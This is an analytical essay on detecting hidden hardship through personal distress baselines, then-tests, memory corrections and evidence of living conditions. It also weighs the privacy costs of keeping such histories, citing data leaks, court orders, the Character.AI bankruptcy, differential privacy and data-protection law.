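In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader sets out when outsiders may question a person's preference. It must conflict with the person's basic flourishing and have formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing. There must also be reason to think the person would change it if their conditions improved and they could examine it. A woman who eats last so that her children get enough may know exactly how it harms her and be making the best of bad options. Khader wants outsiders to work out with such people what should change, because adapting to one hardship doesn't make someone incapable of judging their own life.

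Overriding a person's report is also wrong in itself, because it treats what they say about their own life as a symptom. It can make their testimony worthless, too. If a clinician takes complaints as evidence of distress and contentment as evidence of adaptation, a person with a disability cannot convince the clinician that they live well.

Khader's conditions help distinguish between people whose distress reports all stay low. The women Nussbaum met began to protest once they learned that their water and food could be better. A man who became paraplegic at 40 already knows what it is like to walk, so a clinician can't say he is content only because he doesn't know the alternative. Someone disabled from birth can't compare life with and without the disability from experience, but neither can a clinician who has never been disabled.

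## Keeping lasting harm visible

To find hardship that a personal baseline hides, a service needs something besides the person's recent reports, such as a fixed limit, an older baseline, the person's own memory, or facts about how they live.

### A limit that stays put

For software that monitors people over time, Just and colleagues propose a hybrid baseline. It combines an adaptive baseline with an absolute threshold. The adaptive part is a weighted average of the person's latest measurements, with a range around it:

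baseline = sum of (weight × past value) / sum of weights

usual range = baseline ± k × (SD or a minimum SD, whichever is larger)

Here k sets the width of the range. The software raises an alert if a new value falls outside the range or crosses the threshold. The minimum SD helps with people like Carla, whose reports never vary. If k is 2 and the minimum SD is 0.5, her usual range runs from 1 to 3, and a report of 4 would raise an alert.

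The threshold is meant to catch slow worsening. In the earlier example, someone's distress started at 2 and rose by 0.01 points a day, and the 30-day baseline rose with it. A threshold of 5 would raise an alert after 300 days. A fixed baseline would have shown the rise in about nine weeks, but the threshold works even if nobody kept the older reports.

Just and colleagues give the example of a whole night without sleep, which needs attention in someone with bipolar disorder even if they always sleep badly. This is a good threshold partly because it applies to behaviour, and a night without sleep is much the same event for anyone. But the same distress score can reflect different levels of distress in different people. A woman who underreports by 3 points would reach a threshold of 5 only when her felt distress was 8.

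Just and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to researchers, who can base it on group statistics, expert knowledge or the nature of the task. If they use group statistics, people are again judged against a group norm. Suppose a service sets its threshold to pick out the highest 5% of reports in each town. In a comfortable town where reports average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is about 3.6. In a town where a factory has closed and reports average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, it is about 7.3. A person who reports 5 would get a call in the first town but not in the second, because their neighbours' distress has raised the threshold.

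Ideally, researchers would test a threshold by counting how often it caught real harm. Just and colleagues concede that this is rarely possible, because nobody has an independent measure of states such as mood. They suggest judging a baseline by how well it forecasts the person's next value, so that an improbable value counts as a meaningful change. They also want at least a hundred measurements per person, and ideally thousands. But forecasting can't show where the threshold should go, because after years of hardship, another bad day is the most probable value. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a moral judgment about what nobody should have to live with, and a service should publish its reasons for its choice.

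Ben usually reports 6, so a threshold of 5 would alert staff about him almost every day, and they would probably start to ignore the alerts. A service can avoid this by opening a case at the first alert, setting a review date, and closing the case only when someone has dealt with the cause or agreed with Ben that nothing more can be done for now.

### A baseline frozen in a better period

If a service has reports from before the harm began, it can use them as a fixed baseline and compare all later reports with it. Suppose Ben's distress reports averaged 3 until he lost his job six years ago, and have recently averaged 6. If he reports a 5 today, that is a point better than his recent average but 2 points worse than the fixed baseline.

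It is safer for the service to choose the better period by date, such as the last three months before the job loss, than by the scores themselves. If it searches a year of reports for the calmest month, that month will look calm partly by chance. Suppose someone's usual level hasn't changed all year and their daily reports have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 12 monthly averages will typically be about 0.3 points below their true level. With the smoothing method described earlier, the control limit is only 0.55 points above the baseline, so this error removes more than half the margin and causes false alarms.

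A frozen baseline can't show a loss if the person's reports return to their old level, as they did for the man with the spinal injury. It also can't help anyone whose record began after the harm did.

### Re-rating the past

The then-test, in which people re-rate an earlier state by today's standard, can uncover some of these losses. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives the example of chemotherapy, which can leave patients so tired that they come to see their earlier tiredness as mild. Suppose a woman rated her fatigue 4 before treatment and rates it 5 now, an apparent rise of 1 point. Looking back, she says that by her present standard the earlier fatigue was only a 2:

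recalibration = 2 − 4 = −2

adjusted change = 5 − 2 = +3

The then-test has revealed 2 points of worsening that the original ratings did not show. It could also reveal a loss behind the injured man's unchanged rating of 2. But the scale stops at zero, so people who report little distress have the least room to show a shift. The injured man can lower his old rating by at most 2 points, however far his standard has moved.

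In the 82 then-test studies in the review, researchers found recalibration in 39% of the 1,004 effects they examined. The median size was 0.22 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points on a distress scale with a standard deviation of 2. Most of these studies concern physical illness. For mental health, the reviewers could calculate the size of only one recalibration effect, which was 0.49 standard deviations. A single effect is far too little evidence for a clinic to correct anyone's distress score.

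A study of brain tumour patients shows how the then-test can go wrong. Jakola, Solheim and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, followed 73 people who had glioma surgery at a hospital in Trondheim, Norway. Patients filled in the EQ-5D health questionnaire, on which 1 is perfect health, a few days before surgery and again six months later. At six months they also took the then-test, filling in the questionnaire for how they had been before the operation. On average the two ratings of their health before surgery barely differed, at 0.78 originally and 0.77 in retrospect.

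The average hid shifts in opposite directions. The 16 patients whose health had clearly worsened rated their earlier health 0.13 lower than they had at the time, and the 14 who had clearly improved rated theirs 0.10 higher. In both groups the new ratings of earlier health were closer to current health, so the adjustment made the change look smaller. If a patient who got worse went from 0.80 to 0.60 and re-rated the earlier state as 0.67, the adjustment would reduce the loss from 0.20 to 0.07, which is below the 0.15 that Jakola and colleagues treat as important.

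Jakola and colleagues interpret this as patients lowering their standards when they get worse. But someone who lowers their standards should rate their earlier, better health higher than before, much as the chemotherapy patient decided her earlier fatigue had been mild. Two other explanations fit better. Patients may have judged their past health by how they felt at six months. The lower ratings may also be regression to the mean, because a group picked for falling scores will include people whose first score was too high by chance, and a second rating of the same period would tend to be lower. On a 0–100 rating of their health, the patients who had got worse didn't change their view of the past, which is another reason not to read much into a result from 16 people.

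Patients who rated their earlier health much lower in retrospect were more likely to have had serious surgical complications (27%, compared with 3% of the others). A hospital that used the then-test to adjust its results could therefore hide some of the harm done by its operations. Jakola and colleagues also note that many of the patients had cognitive problems, which may have affected their recall.

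### Memory as an anchor

Economists have applied the same idea to surveys of life satisfaction. In the British survey that Kaiser corrected using people's memories, events that lowered satisfaction usually also lowered people's standards for a satisfying life. If a man who loses his job also lowers his standards, his rating falls by less than his satisfaction does. But Kaiser's corrections were usually too small to change a conclusion.

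Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, got much larger corrections. Kaiser's survey had asked people only whether they were more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. Prati and Senik used surveys in which people gave their past satisfaction a number, which makes it possible to estimate how far the scale has moved. In the simpler of their two versions, the whole scale moves up or down:

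corrected change = rating now − (remembered rating + memory error)

To estimate the memory error, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives on a 0–10 scale. Two weeks later, they asked the same people to rate their lives as of two weeks before. The remembered ratings averaged 0.12 points lower than the originals. People's standards should hardly change in two weeks, so they treated the difference as memory error.

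Prati and Senik's most striking case is Ukraine, where average life satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But in 2023 people rated their lives of five years earlier well above their present ones. Suppose a woman rated her life 5 in both years but in 2023 remembered 2018 as a 7. Her corrected change is 5 − 7.12, or about −2.1. For the country as a whole, Prati and Senik estimate a fall of about two points, which a comparison with a fixed 2018 baseline would have missed.

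The survey interviewed different people in the two years, so part of the result may come from who was still there to answer. Prati and Senik also advise against using the 0.12 estimate of memory error outside Western countries, because a similar test in South Africa gave 0.44. A larger memory error would make the estimated fall in Ukraine even larger, so it wouldn't support the flat result.

Memory is a weak anchor because it is often biased, as the same two economists have shown. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, Prati and Senik (2020) compared what 20,269 people in the British survey said about the past year with the ratings they had given. The two agreed only about 46% of the time. Of the people who rated their satisfaction 6 out of 7, 23% described an improvement that didn't appear in their ratings, while only 3% described a decline that didn't. Dissatisfied people tended to do the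 reverse. Prati and Senik found the same asymmetry among more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*.

This bias makes the memory anchor least reliable for people who have adapted to hardship, whose ordinary reports most need checking. If they now feel fairly content, they will tend to remember the past as worse than it was, so their adjusted change looks like an improvement even if they have lost a great deal. People who are unhappy today tend to remember the past as better than it was, which makes their loss look too large.

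All of these studies start from the fact that people's memories of their past satisfaction differ from what they said at the time. In 2020 Prati and Senik attributed the gap to faulty memory, and in 2026 they attributed most of it to a change in how people used the scale. They acknowledge that their data can't separate such a change from a real change in feeling either. Using their corrected series means assuming that nobody adapts, while using the raw ratings means assuming that nobody recalibrates. They call both assumptions implausibly extreme and expect the truth to lie somewhere between.

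There is some evidence that the corrected ratings contain real information. In a German survey from the 1980s, life events such as marriage and job loss explained 1.1% of the variation in people's raw changes in satisfaction, and 1.5% or 2.2% of the variation in the corrected changes, depending on the version. But the corrected changes would also fit life events better if people inferred their past feelings from their current circumstances. A man who has just lost his job may assume he was happier last year, and his memory will then fit the event better than his old rating did.

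The result can depend on which version of the correction is used. When a husband or wife died, the survivor's raw rating fell by 0.60 points on average. If the whole scale moves up or down, the corrected fall is 0.80 points. If the bottom of the scale stays fixed and the top moves, the corrected fall is 0.04, with a margin of error of about a point. These figures are rough because only 70 people in the data had been widowed. Still, a clinic would have no way of knowing which version suited a particular widowed patient.

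Errors also build up. Prati and Senik link many comparisons to cover long periods, and a service that did this yearly for one patient would add a new memory error at each link. Ten yearly errors of 0.12 points in the same direction would add up to 1.2 points. Prati and Senik found that the average error in recalling income was about the same after one year as after two, but that doesn't show how well people remember distress from a decade ago. For one patient, a remembered rating is more useful for starting a conversation than for correcting ratings.

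### The best and worst of one's life

Another way to use someone's past is to ask them to place the present between the best and worst periods of their life. Ben might say that the years before he lost his job were the best, the winter his mother died was the worst, and this month is closer to the worst. His usual 6 then no longer looks like a habit of giving high numbers. This method doesn't require old records, but Ben must remember both periods well enough to compare them with the present.

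People's answers are hard to compare, because one person's worst period may be milder than another's best. A person's answer also changes after they live through something worse, as it did for the woman whose kidney stones made her chronic pain seem milder.

Researchers have dealt with moving ends by asking people to write them down. *Response shift results* describes a version of Cantril's ladder, a scale named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, in which people describe the best and worst lives they can imagine before rating their own. At a later session they place their old descriptions on the new scale, which extends beyond both ends in case the old extremes no longer fit. The old rating can then be converted:

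old rating on the new scale = old best + (old rating / 10) × (old worst − old best)

Suppose Ben rates his distress from 0, for the best life he can imagine, to 10, for the worst. Last year he rated himself 6 and described the worst life as losing his flat. This year he can imagine worse, so he places that description at 8 and leaves the old best at 0. His old 6 becomes 4.8 on the new scale. If he reports 6 again, he is 1.2 points worse off than last year, even though his rating hasn't changed. This method relies less on memory than the then-test, because Ben only has to judge a written description. But he may now picture losing his flat differently, a weakness the method shares with vignettes.

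People's ideas of the best and worst possible life change over time. In Prati and Senik's US survey, 42% of respondents said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, and 20% said it was lower. About half said their idea of the worst possible life had changed. The ladder usually asks about "the best possible life for you", which is a further problem for people with few options. If Carla doesn't think a better life is possible for her, she may place herself near the top.

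### Evidence from outside the report

A service can also check, at least in part, whether someone has enough to eat, clean water, a safe home, treatment for an illness and money for the rent. This evidence doesn't depend on how strongly they word their distress or on what they are used to, and it is useful on the first day.

Records made at the time are more reliable than memory. *Unemployment, retrospective error, and life satisfaction* (2005) compared what people in a German survey said about being unemployed at the time with what they said a year later. A year later, they left out 13% of the periods of unemployment and misreported another 7%. People with a weak attachment to the job market, such as women with children, were the most likely to leave them out. People who forget a whole period without work are unlikely to remember exactly how distressed they were.

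As with the threshold on reports, the choice of facts matters. A service should use facts about the person, such as having eaten once today. If it treats everyone in a poor district as deprived, it has gone back to group correction. The standard should also be based on what harms people, as the glucose limit for diabetes is, rather than on what is common locally. If most of a village is malnourished, a threshold based on the village average would make malnutrition look normal.

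Income needs particular care, because a single indicator can mislead much as a single distress report can. Ukraine's economy grew by 5.3% in 2023, but Prati and Senik estimate that people were far less satisfied that year than before the war. They take this as a sign that their method measures more than economic growth. The growth also followed a collapse in 2022, so one year's figure is weak evidence of how people were living.

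Outside evidence can't show how someone feels. A man who uses a wheelchair may be content, as research on the disability paradox suggests, and a woman with a safe home and a good salary may be desperate. If someone has no clean water, a clinic can record that next to their distress score and treat it as a reason to act in its own right, but it shouldn't add 3 points to the score.

### The remedies applied to Ada, Ben and Carla

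The table applies each remedy to the three people from the earlier example. It assumes that the clinic has Ben's reports of 3 from before he lost his job, that he now re-rates that period as a 1, and that Ada's use of the scale hasn't changed. Carla has no clean water at home and often eats only once a day, while Ada and Ben have enough food and safe homes. Ada's and Ben's reports each have a standard deviation of 1, and Carla's reports never vary.

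| | Ada (usually 2, today 5) | Ben (usually 6, today 5) | Carla (always 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside own usual range | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Report of 5 or more | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| Change from a frozen baseline | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Change after a then-test | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| Today against best and worst periods | Closer to the worst | Closer to the worst | The two hardly differ |
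| Lacks food, water or safety | No alert | No alert | Alert |

Any method that uses recent reports will detect Ada's distress. Comparing Ben's reports with his own usual range misses his distress, but a threshold on reports or a comparison with his better years detects it. If he had never had better years, only the threshold would detect it, and only because he describes his distress strongly enough to reach it.

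Every method based on reports gives the same result for Carla, because she has no better period to freeze as a baseline, re-rate or remember. Lowering the report threshold to 2 would include her, but also nearly everyone else, among them the contented woman in a comfortable home who has reported 2 for years. The service can distinguish the two women only by using evidence about their living conditions. It can check that evidence case by case or build it into a hybrid baseline as an absolute threshold on food, water or safety.

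The same threshold on conditions misses Ada and Ben, who are distressed without being deprived in these ways. A service therefore needs at least one check on change, one on the level of reports and one on conditions. It shouldn't merge the results into a single score, because a good result on one check could then cancel a bad result on another.

### Asking before overriding

When someone reports low distress despite bad conditions, they are usually the best source of an explanation. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, interviewed people at length about how they arrive at a rating, and present the interviews as evidence against assuming that people use the scale consistently. A nurse can do a short version of such an interview in a few minutes by asking Carla what her 2 means to her, what a 6 would be like and when she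 last had one.

The nurse can then point out that Carla marked 2 but also said she eats once a day, and ask how she manages. Carla may say that she is fasting, or that she is saving for her daughter's school fees and has thought it through. She may say that everyone she knows eats once a day. Or she may say that the last person who asked did nothing about it, in which case her 2 reflects what she expects from the service more than how she feels.

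These questions can also influence her answer. If the nurse keeps asking until the number rises, the new number partly reflects the nurse's prompting. It helps to ask once, in private, and to use the same questions with people whose reports look surprisingly high. Some people have good reasons not to disclose their distress. A mother who fears losing her children may keep reporting 2 however kindly the nurse asks, and she is more likely to talk if she knows who will see her answer.

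Suppose Carla listens to the question and still says 2. The clinic should record 2 as her distress report, because it has no better information about how she feels. It can offer her food and help with the water supply anyway, since neither depends on her being distressed, and she can accept or refuse. In most disagreements like this, nobody has to decide whether the person's report is right.

Waiting for agreement is sometimes dangerous. A man with bipolar disorder who hasn't slept all night may sincerely report no distress because he is becoming manic and feels wonderful. His clinician has reason to act on the lost sleep whatever he says about his mood. Before acting, she should still ask him about it, tell him why she is worried, and leave his report in the record as he gave it.

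## What keeping a personal history costs in privacy

Most of the checks described so far work better with a long record of a person's distress reports, but such a record describes many of their worst days. Group correction needs only one fact about a person, such as their sex, ethnicity or military service. The fact may be sensitive, and a service that stores it could use it to discriminate. But a nurse can apply the correction during the appointment without recording the fact.

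A personal baseline needs about 50 days of reports. Ben's would show the week he lost his job and the winter his mother died. A baseline built from behaviour needs far more data, because phones log so many events. Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Screen Time*, analysed logs from an app that people use to cut down on distracting apps. The most typical person in their largest group had 23,753 timestamped attempts to open an app.

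### A usual pattern can identify someone

Removing the name from such a record doesn't make it anonymous. Schmitt and colleagues tested whether software could match an unlabelled record of app use to the right person based on which apps the person opened, when, and in what order.

| Group | People | Right on the first guess | Right within five guesses | First guess by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
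| Danish adolescents | 243 | 22% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Young people in Germany | 262 | 22% | 42% | 0.4% |
| Users worldwide | 1,467 | 15% | 30% | 0.07% |

Before the German data were collected, the study was judged in an internal assessment to need no formal ethics vote, partly on the grounds that such data could not identify anyone. The risk of identification is still smaller than the percentages might suggest, because the software chose among at most 1,467 known participants, and an outsider would need a second record of the same person with a name attached. Advertisers and phone companies may have such a record, but a neighbour probably doesn't.

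Body signals can identify people too. According to *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025), fitness trackers can use a wearer's unique baseline to confirm who is wearing them, and researchers have re-identified people from small fragments of wearable data. A personal baseline works best when people differ from each other and each person changes little over time. The same conditions make it possible to identify a person from their record.

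A baseline reduced to one average is much less revealing. Judging by the spreads that Schat and colleagues estimated for negative emotions, comparing two separate 50-day averages for the same person would typically narrow a group about ninefold, for example from 1,467 people to about 170 candidates.

Written messages can reveal who wrote them, even under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model internet access and pseudonymous text. It identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in research interviews with high precision. They also split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and tested whether software could match the two. A person who opens a new account to leave a bad year behind may therefore still be recognisable from what they write and how they write it.

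Someone who knows whose record it is can also infer things the person never disclosed. *Student Mental Health Screening via Fitbit Data Collected During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) used wristband data to screen students for mental health problems. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) lists location, movement and typing patterns among the possible markers of anxiety and depression, but stresses that sensors measure behaviour, not mental health itself. An employer with such data could wrongly suspect depression in a worker who was losing sleep because of a new baby. The worker would lose out and might never learn why.

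### Breaches

Chatbot companies have already exposed conversations of the kind a distress baseline would use. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that a badly configured database at Chat & Ask AI, an app built on other companies' models, left about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users open to outsiders. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or how to write a suicide note. An independent researcher found the flaw and checked a sample of about 60,000 users to confirm its extent.

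Another go-between service, 302.ai, left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible storage. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes more than 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates and home addresses, and archives that included summaries of conversations. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files. The security company Oversecured examined 17 companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, and reported that ten had flaws that could expose conversation histories, according to Biometric Update's *Aura breach and AI companion app flaws sharpen privacy fears*. Oversecured sells app security and benefits from finding flaws, but the two leaks show that the danger is real.

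### Courts

A court order can also take away a company's control over its records. In 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumers' ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including deleted ones, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but that the company still stores some data from April to September of that year. The order did not affect business customers whose conversations OpenAI never stores.

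In the same litigation, a judge ruled in January 2026 that OpenAI must give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT logs. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the judge accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected those interests well enough: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties may use the logs. Lermen and colleagues' work weakens the second safeguard, since the text itself can reveal who wrote it. The third still matters, because lawyers who obey the order won't try to find out who wrote what.

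Courts also use individual conversations as evidence. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* reports that The Washington Post found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data on 84 accounts. These numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and most people who report distress will never see their words in court. But a parent in a custody dispute or an employee suing over stress is more exposed, because their opponent has a reason to ask for the record and could easily quote selectively from a long series of distress scores.

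### Sale and reuse

BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asked new customers to fill in a health questionnaire. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that BetterHelp promised to keep health data private, then passed questionnaire information and email addresses to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. In 2023 the agency ordered BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The company must also get people's express consent before sharing their data with certain other companies, and limit how long it keeps the data. BetterHelp said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2023).

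A personal history can also be sold when the company holding it goes bankrupt. Character.AI, whose users talk to simulated characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and arranged to sell its platform to a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs. According to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, the assets included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, along with Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the contract did not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour deletion requests.

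Character.AI replied that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The company said that the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no data from under-18 users would move. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reported that the court hearing was set for 7 and 8 December 2026. Whatever the court decides, the case shows that a company's promise about a record is weak when the record may outlast the company. A clinic's patients face the same problem if the clinic buys its monitoring software from a start-up.

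### When people report less because someone keeps the record

The harms described so far happen after someone reports distress, but people who foresee them may report less, which makes their baseline less accurate and reduces their chance of getting help. *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It compared the US Army's routine screening of soldiers returning from combat, which goes on their record, with an anonymous survey in the same brigade. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often when they answered anonymously.

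Soldiers have careers at stake, so the effect may be smaller in other groups. Passive recording also seems to bother people less than answering questions does. Schmitt and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 19 American adolescents let an app log their phone use for a month. They had few privacy worries and largely forgot the app was there, though teenagers who did worry would probably not have joined.

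Many people may not yet know enough about who can read their chatbot conversations to hold back. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* cites a survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, in which 75% of respondents didn't know that law enforcement could subpoena these conversations. TechRadar also reports that a Florida woman faces charges after Anthropic's software flagged her conversations with its chatbot Claude, staff reviewed them and the company contacted the police. She had reportedly used Claude as a diary without knowing that staff could read it.

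If someone has always held back by the same amount, subtracting their usual report removes the effect. The comparison becomes misleading if they learn about the record partway through and start holding back. Suppose a man usually reports 6, then reads a story like the one from Florida and begins to report 2 points less than he otherwise would. If his distress stays the same, his reports fall to 4 and he appears to have improved. If his distress later rises by 2 points, he reports 6 again and the clinic sees no change.

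### Three numbers instead of fifty reports

A service can reduce these risks by keeping less. To compute a mean and a standard deviation, it doesn't need the old reports. It needs only the number of reports so far (n), their mean (m), and the sum of their squared distances from the mean (S). When a new report x arrives, the software updates all three and discards x:

new n = n + 1

new m = m + (x − m) / new n

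new S = S + (x − m) × (x − new m)

SD = √(S / (n − 1))

Suppose Ada has made 49 reports with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so S, the sum of squared deviations from the mean, is 48. Today she reports 5. The new mean is 2 + 3/50, or 2.06, and the new S is 48 + 3 × 2.94, or 56.82. Her standard deviation becomes √(56.82/49), or about 1.08. The service would get the same results from all 50 reports. If it also smooths the series, it stores the latest smoothed value as a fourth number, alongside the count, the mean and S.

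Anyone who steals the three numbers learns that Ada's distress is usually low and fairly steady, but not what she reported on the night her marriage ended. Ben's summary is sensitive even without his individual reports, because his mean is 6.

A service that keeps only totals cannot go back and reconsider its judgments. For the participant described earlier, whose grandmother died on day 45, researchers got a better baseline by leaving out the month of grief. With only one set of totals for the whole period, they could not have done this, compared weekends with weekdays, or noticed that the person's answers were drifting. A patient who thought the clinic had misjudged them would have no past reports to point to.

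Keeping three numbers for each month, or only 36 a year, recovers some of this. The service can combine monthly totals exactly, so it can drop a month that turns out to have been unusual. It still can't separate the days within a month unless it decides in advance to keep separate totals for weekends.

Old copies of the totals can also undo the protection. Someone who has yesterday's backup and today's file can multiply each mean by its number of reports and subtract:

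50 × 2.06 − 49 × 2 = 103 − 98 = 5

The difference is the report that Ada made today.

### Adding noise

One defence against this subtraction is to add a random amount to the mean before storing or sharing it. Differential privacy, a mathematical approach to limiting what a published statistic reveals, shows how much noise to add. On a 0–10 scale, changing one of 50 reports can move their average by at most 10/50, or 0.2 points. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides, with

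scale of the noise = largest effect of one report / ε

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, the noise scale is 0.2. Changing any single report can then change the probability of a given noisy average by at most a factor of about 2.7, so someone who sees the average can learn little about any one evening.

Noise with a scale of 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. For someone whose reports have a standard deviation of 1, the smoothing method described earlier puts the control limit 0.55 points above the mean. In about 3% of people, the noise would lower the baseline by more than that, putting the limit below their true usual level and causing constant false alarms. In another 3%, it would raise the baseline by more than 0.55 points, which would more than double the margin and hide a moderate rise. After only seven reports, one report can move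 the average by 1.43 points, so the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and makes the baseline useless. Adding noise is therefore suitable only once a person has a long history.

The protection hides single reports but not the person's usual level, because hiding a whole history would take noise with a scale of 10 on ratings that only run from 0 to 10. It also weakens with repeated publication. If a service publishes a new average of the latest 50 days every day, each report contributes to 50 averages and its guaranteed ε rises from 1 to 50, which is no meaningful protection. Publishing a fixed baseline once avoids this. The standard deviation needs its own noise. None of this noise helps if the service keeps the exact reports in another file.

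### Storing data on the device, or for less time

If the baseline stays on the person's phone, the service receives only an alert when a report crosses the limit. A leak at the company would then expose the alerts but not the history. But people close to the owner can easily read the phone, and a violent partner may be a bigger threat than a hacker. Police can also search phones. Digital Trends describes a man in Missouri who let officers search his, where they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tie him to damage to 17 cars. Unless people share their reports, the service also cannot count its false alarms or use the reports as a starting point for other patients.

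Deleting old reports limits how much data can be stolen at any one time. A baseline that averages the latest 50 days needs nothing older, so the service can delete each report on day 51. But this also erases the record of any earlier, better period, which is what revealed Ben's loss and would reveal a slow decline. Someone who stops reporting for two months also faces a new cold start when they return. If they left in a good year and came back in a crisis, their new baseline would come entirely from the crisis.

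| Method | What an intruder finds | What the service gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | Usual level and spread | Context, and the means to re-check an old baseline |
| Running totals with noise | A blurred usual level | Accuracy, especially with few reports |
| Storage on the device | Alerts only, unless they have the phone | Checks on its own accuracy, and the history if the phone is lost |
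| Expiry after 50 days | The latest 50 days | Any earlier, better period |

A service could combine these methods by deleting reports after 50 days but keeping three numbers from a period that the person agrees was a good one. That preserves the most useful comparison for someone like Ben with little loss of privacy. The service can't promise that it will always delete reports on time, as the order against OpenAI showed.

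### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about signs of danger for use in later conversations. For example, an apparently ordinary question about medicines may mean something else if the person talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and currently focuses on suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

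OpenAI tested the notes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 20% to about 28%. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. These are all OpenAI's own results, and they measure how the model responded, not whether anyone was safer.

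In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because the model carries errors forward. If a note wrongly records that a novelist was planning her own death when she was writing about a character's, she may get guarded answers until the note expires. The announcement doesn't give the retention period or mention any way for users to read and correct a note.

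A safety summary records that something alarming happened but not the person's usual level of distress or how much it varies, so it is not a personal baseline. Suppose two people write "I can't go on like this". One writes it every Monday about his job, and the other has never written anything like it. The statement is a much bigger change for the second person, but a note that only recorded the statement would not show this. The notes work more like a stored record of when someone crossed an absolute threshold. They will also tend to miss people who have learned to report little, because the model has nothing to write down when someone never mentions danger.

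A short note protects privacy much better than a stored conversation in most respects, because it leaves out the names, quarrels and confessions around the dangerous remark. But it is also easier to misuse. A thief would have to search millions of chats to find people who had talked about suicide, whereas a file of safety notes would already list them. The conversation summaries in the 302.ai leak and the risk scores among Character.AI's assets suggest that such files need at least as much protection as the chats they came from.

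### The rules in force

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data about physical or mental health as a special category. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or treatment by professionals bound to secrecy. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly get the same protection, so step counts that a company uses to infer depression are probably covered. Ethnicity is also a special category, but sex and age are not, so correcting for sex or age is legally easier than keeping a personal baseline. The GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, so a service that could work with three numbers would have to justify keeping fifty reports.

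Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes software that judges mood from how someone types, but not from what they write. The ban could therefore fail to cover an employer's chatbot that scored workers' messages for distress, though the GDPR would still apply. The Act also classes pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, so a system that detects pain from a child's face doesn't count as emotion recognition.

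The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most chatbots and wellness apps. Some states have tried to fill the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers health information that a company infers from other data. Companies need consent to collect more of this information than a requested service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can demand deletion and can sue over violations. The Act does not count a transfer in a bankruptcy as a sale if the transfer meets the Act's other requirements, so it would not automatically stop a deal like Character.AI's. Nevada has a similar law, but individuals can't sue under it.

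None of these laws gives conversations with a chatbot the protection that conversations with a doctor or lawyer have. In February 2026 a US judge rejected an executive's claim that attorney-client privilege covered his conversations with Claude.

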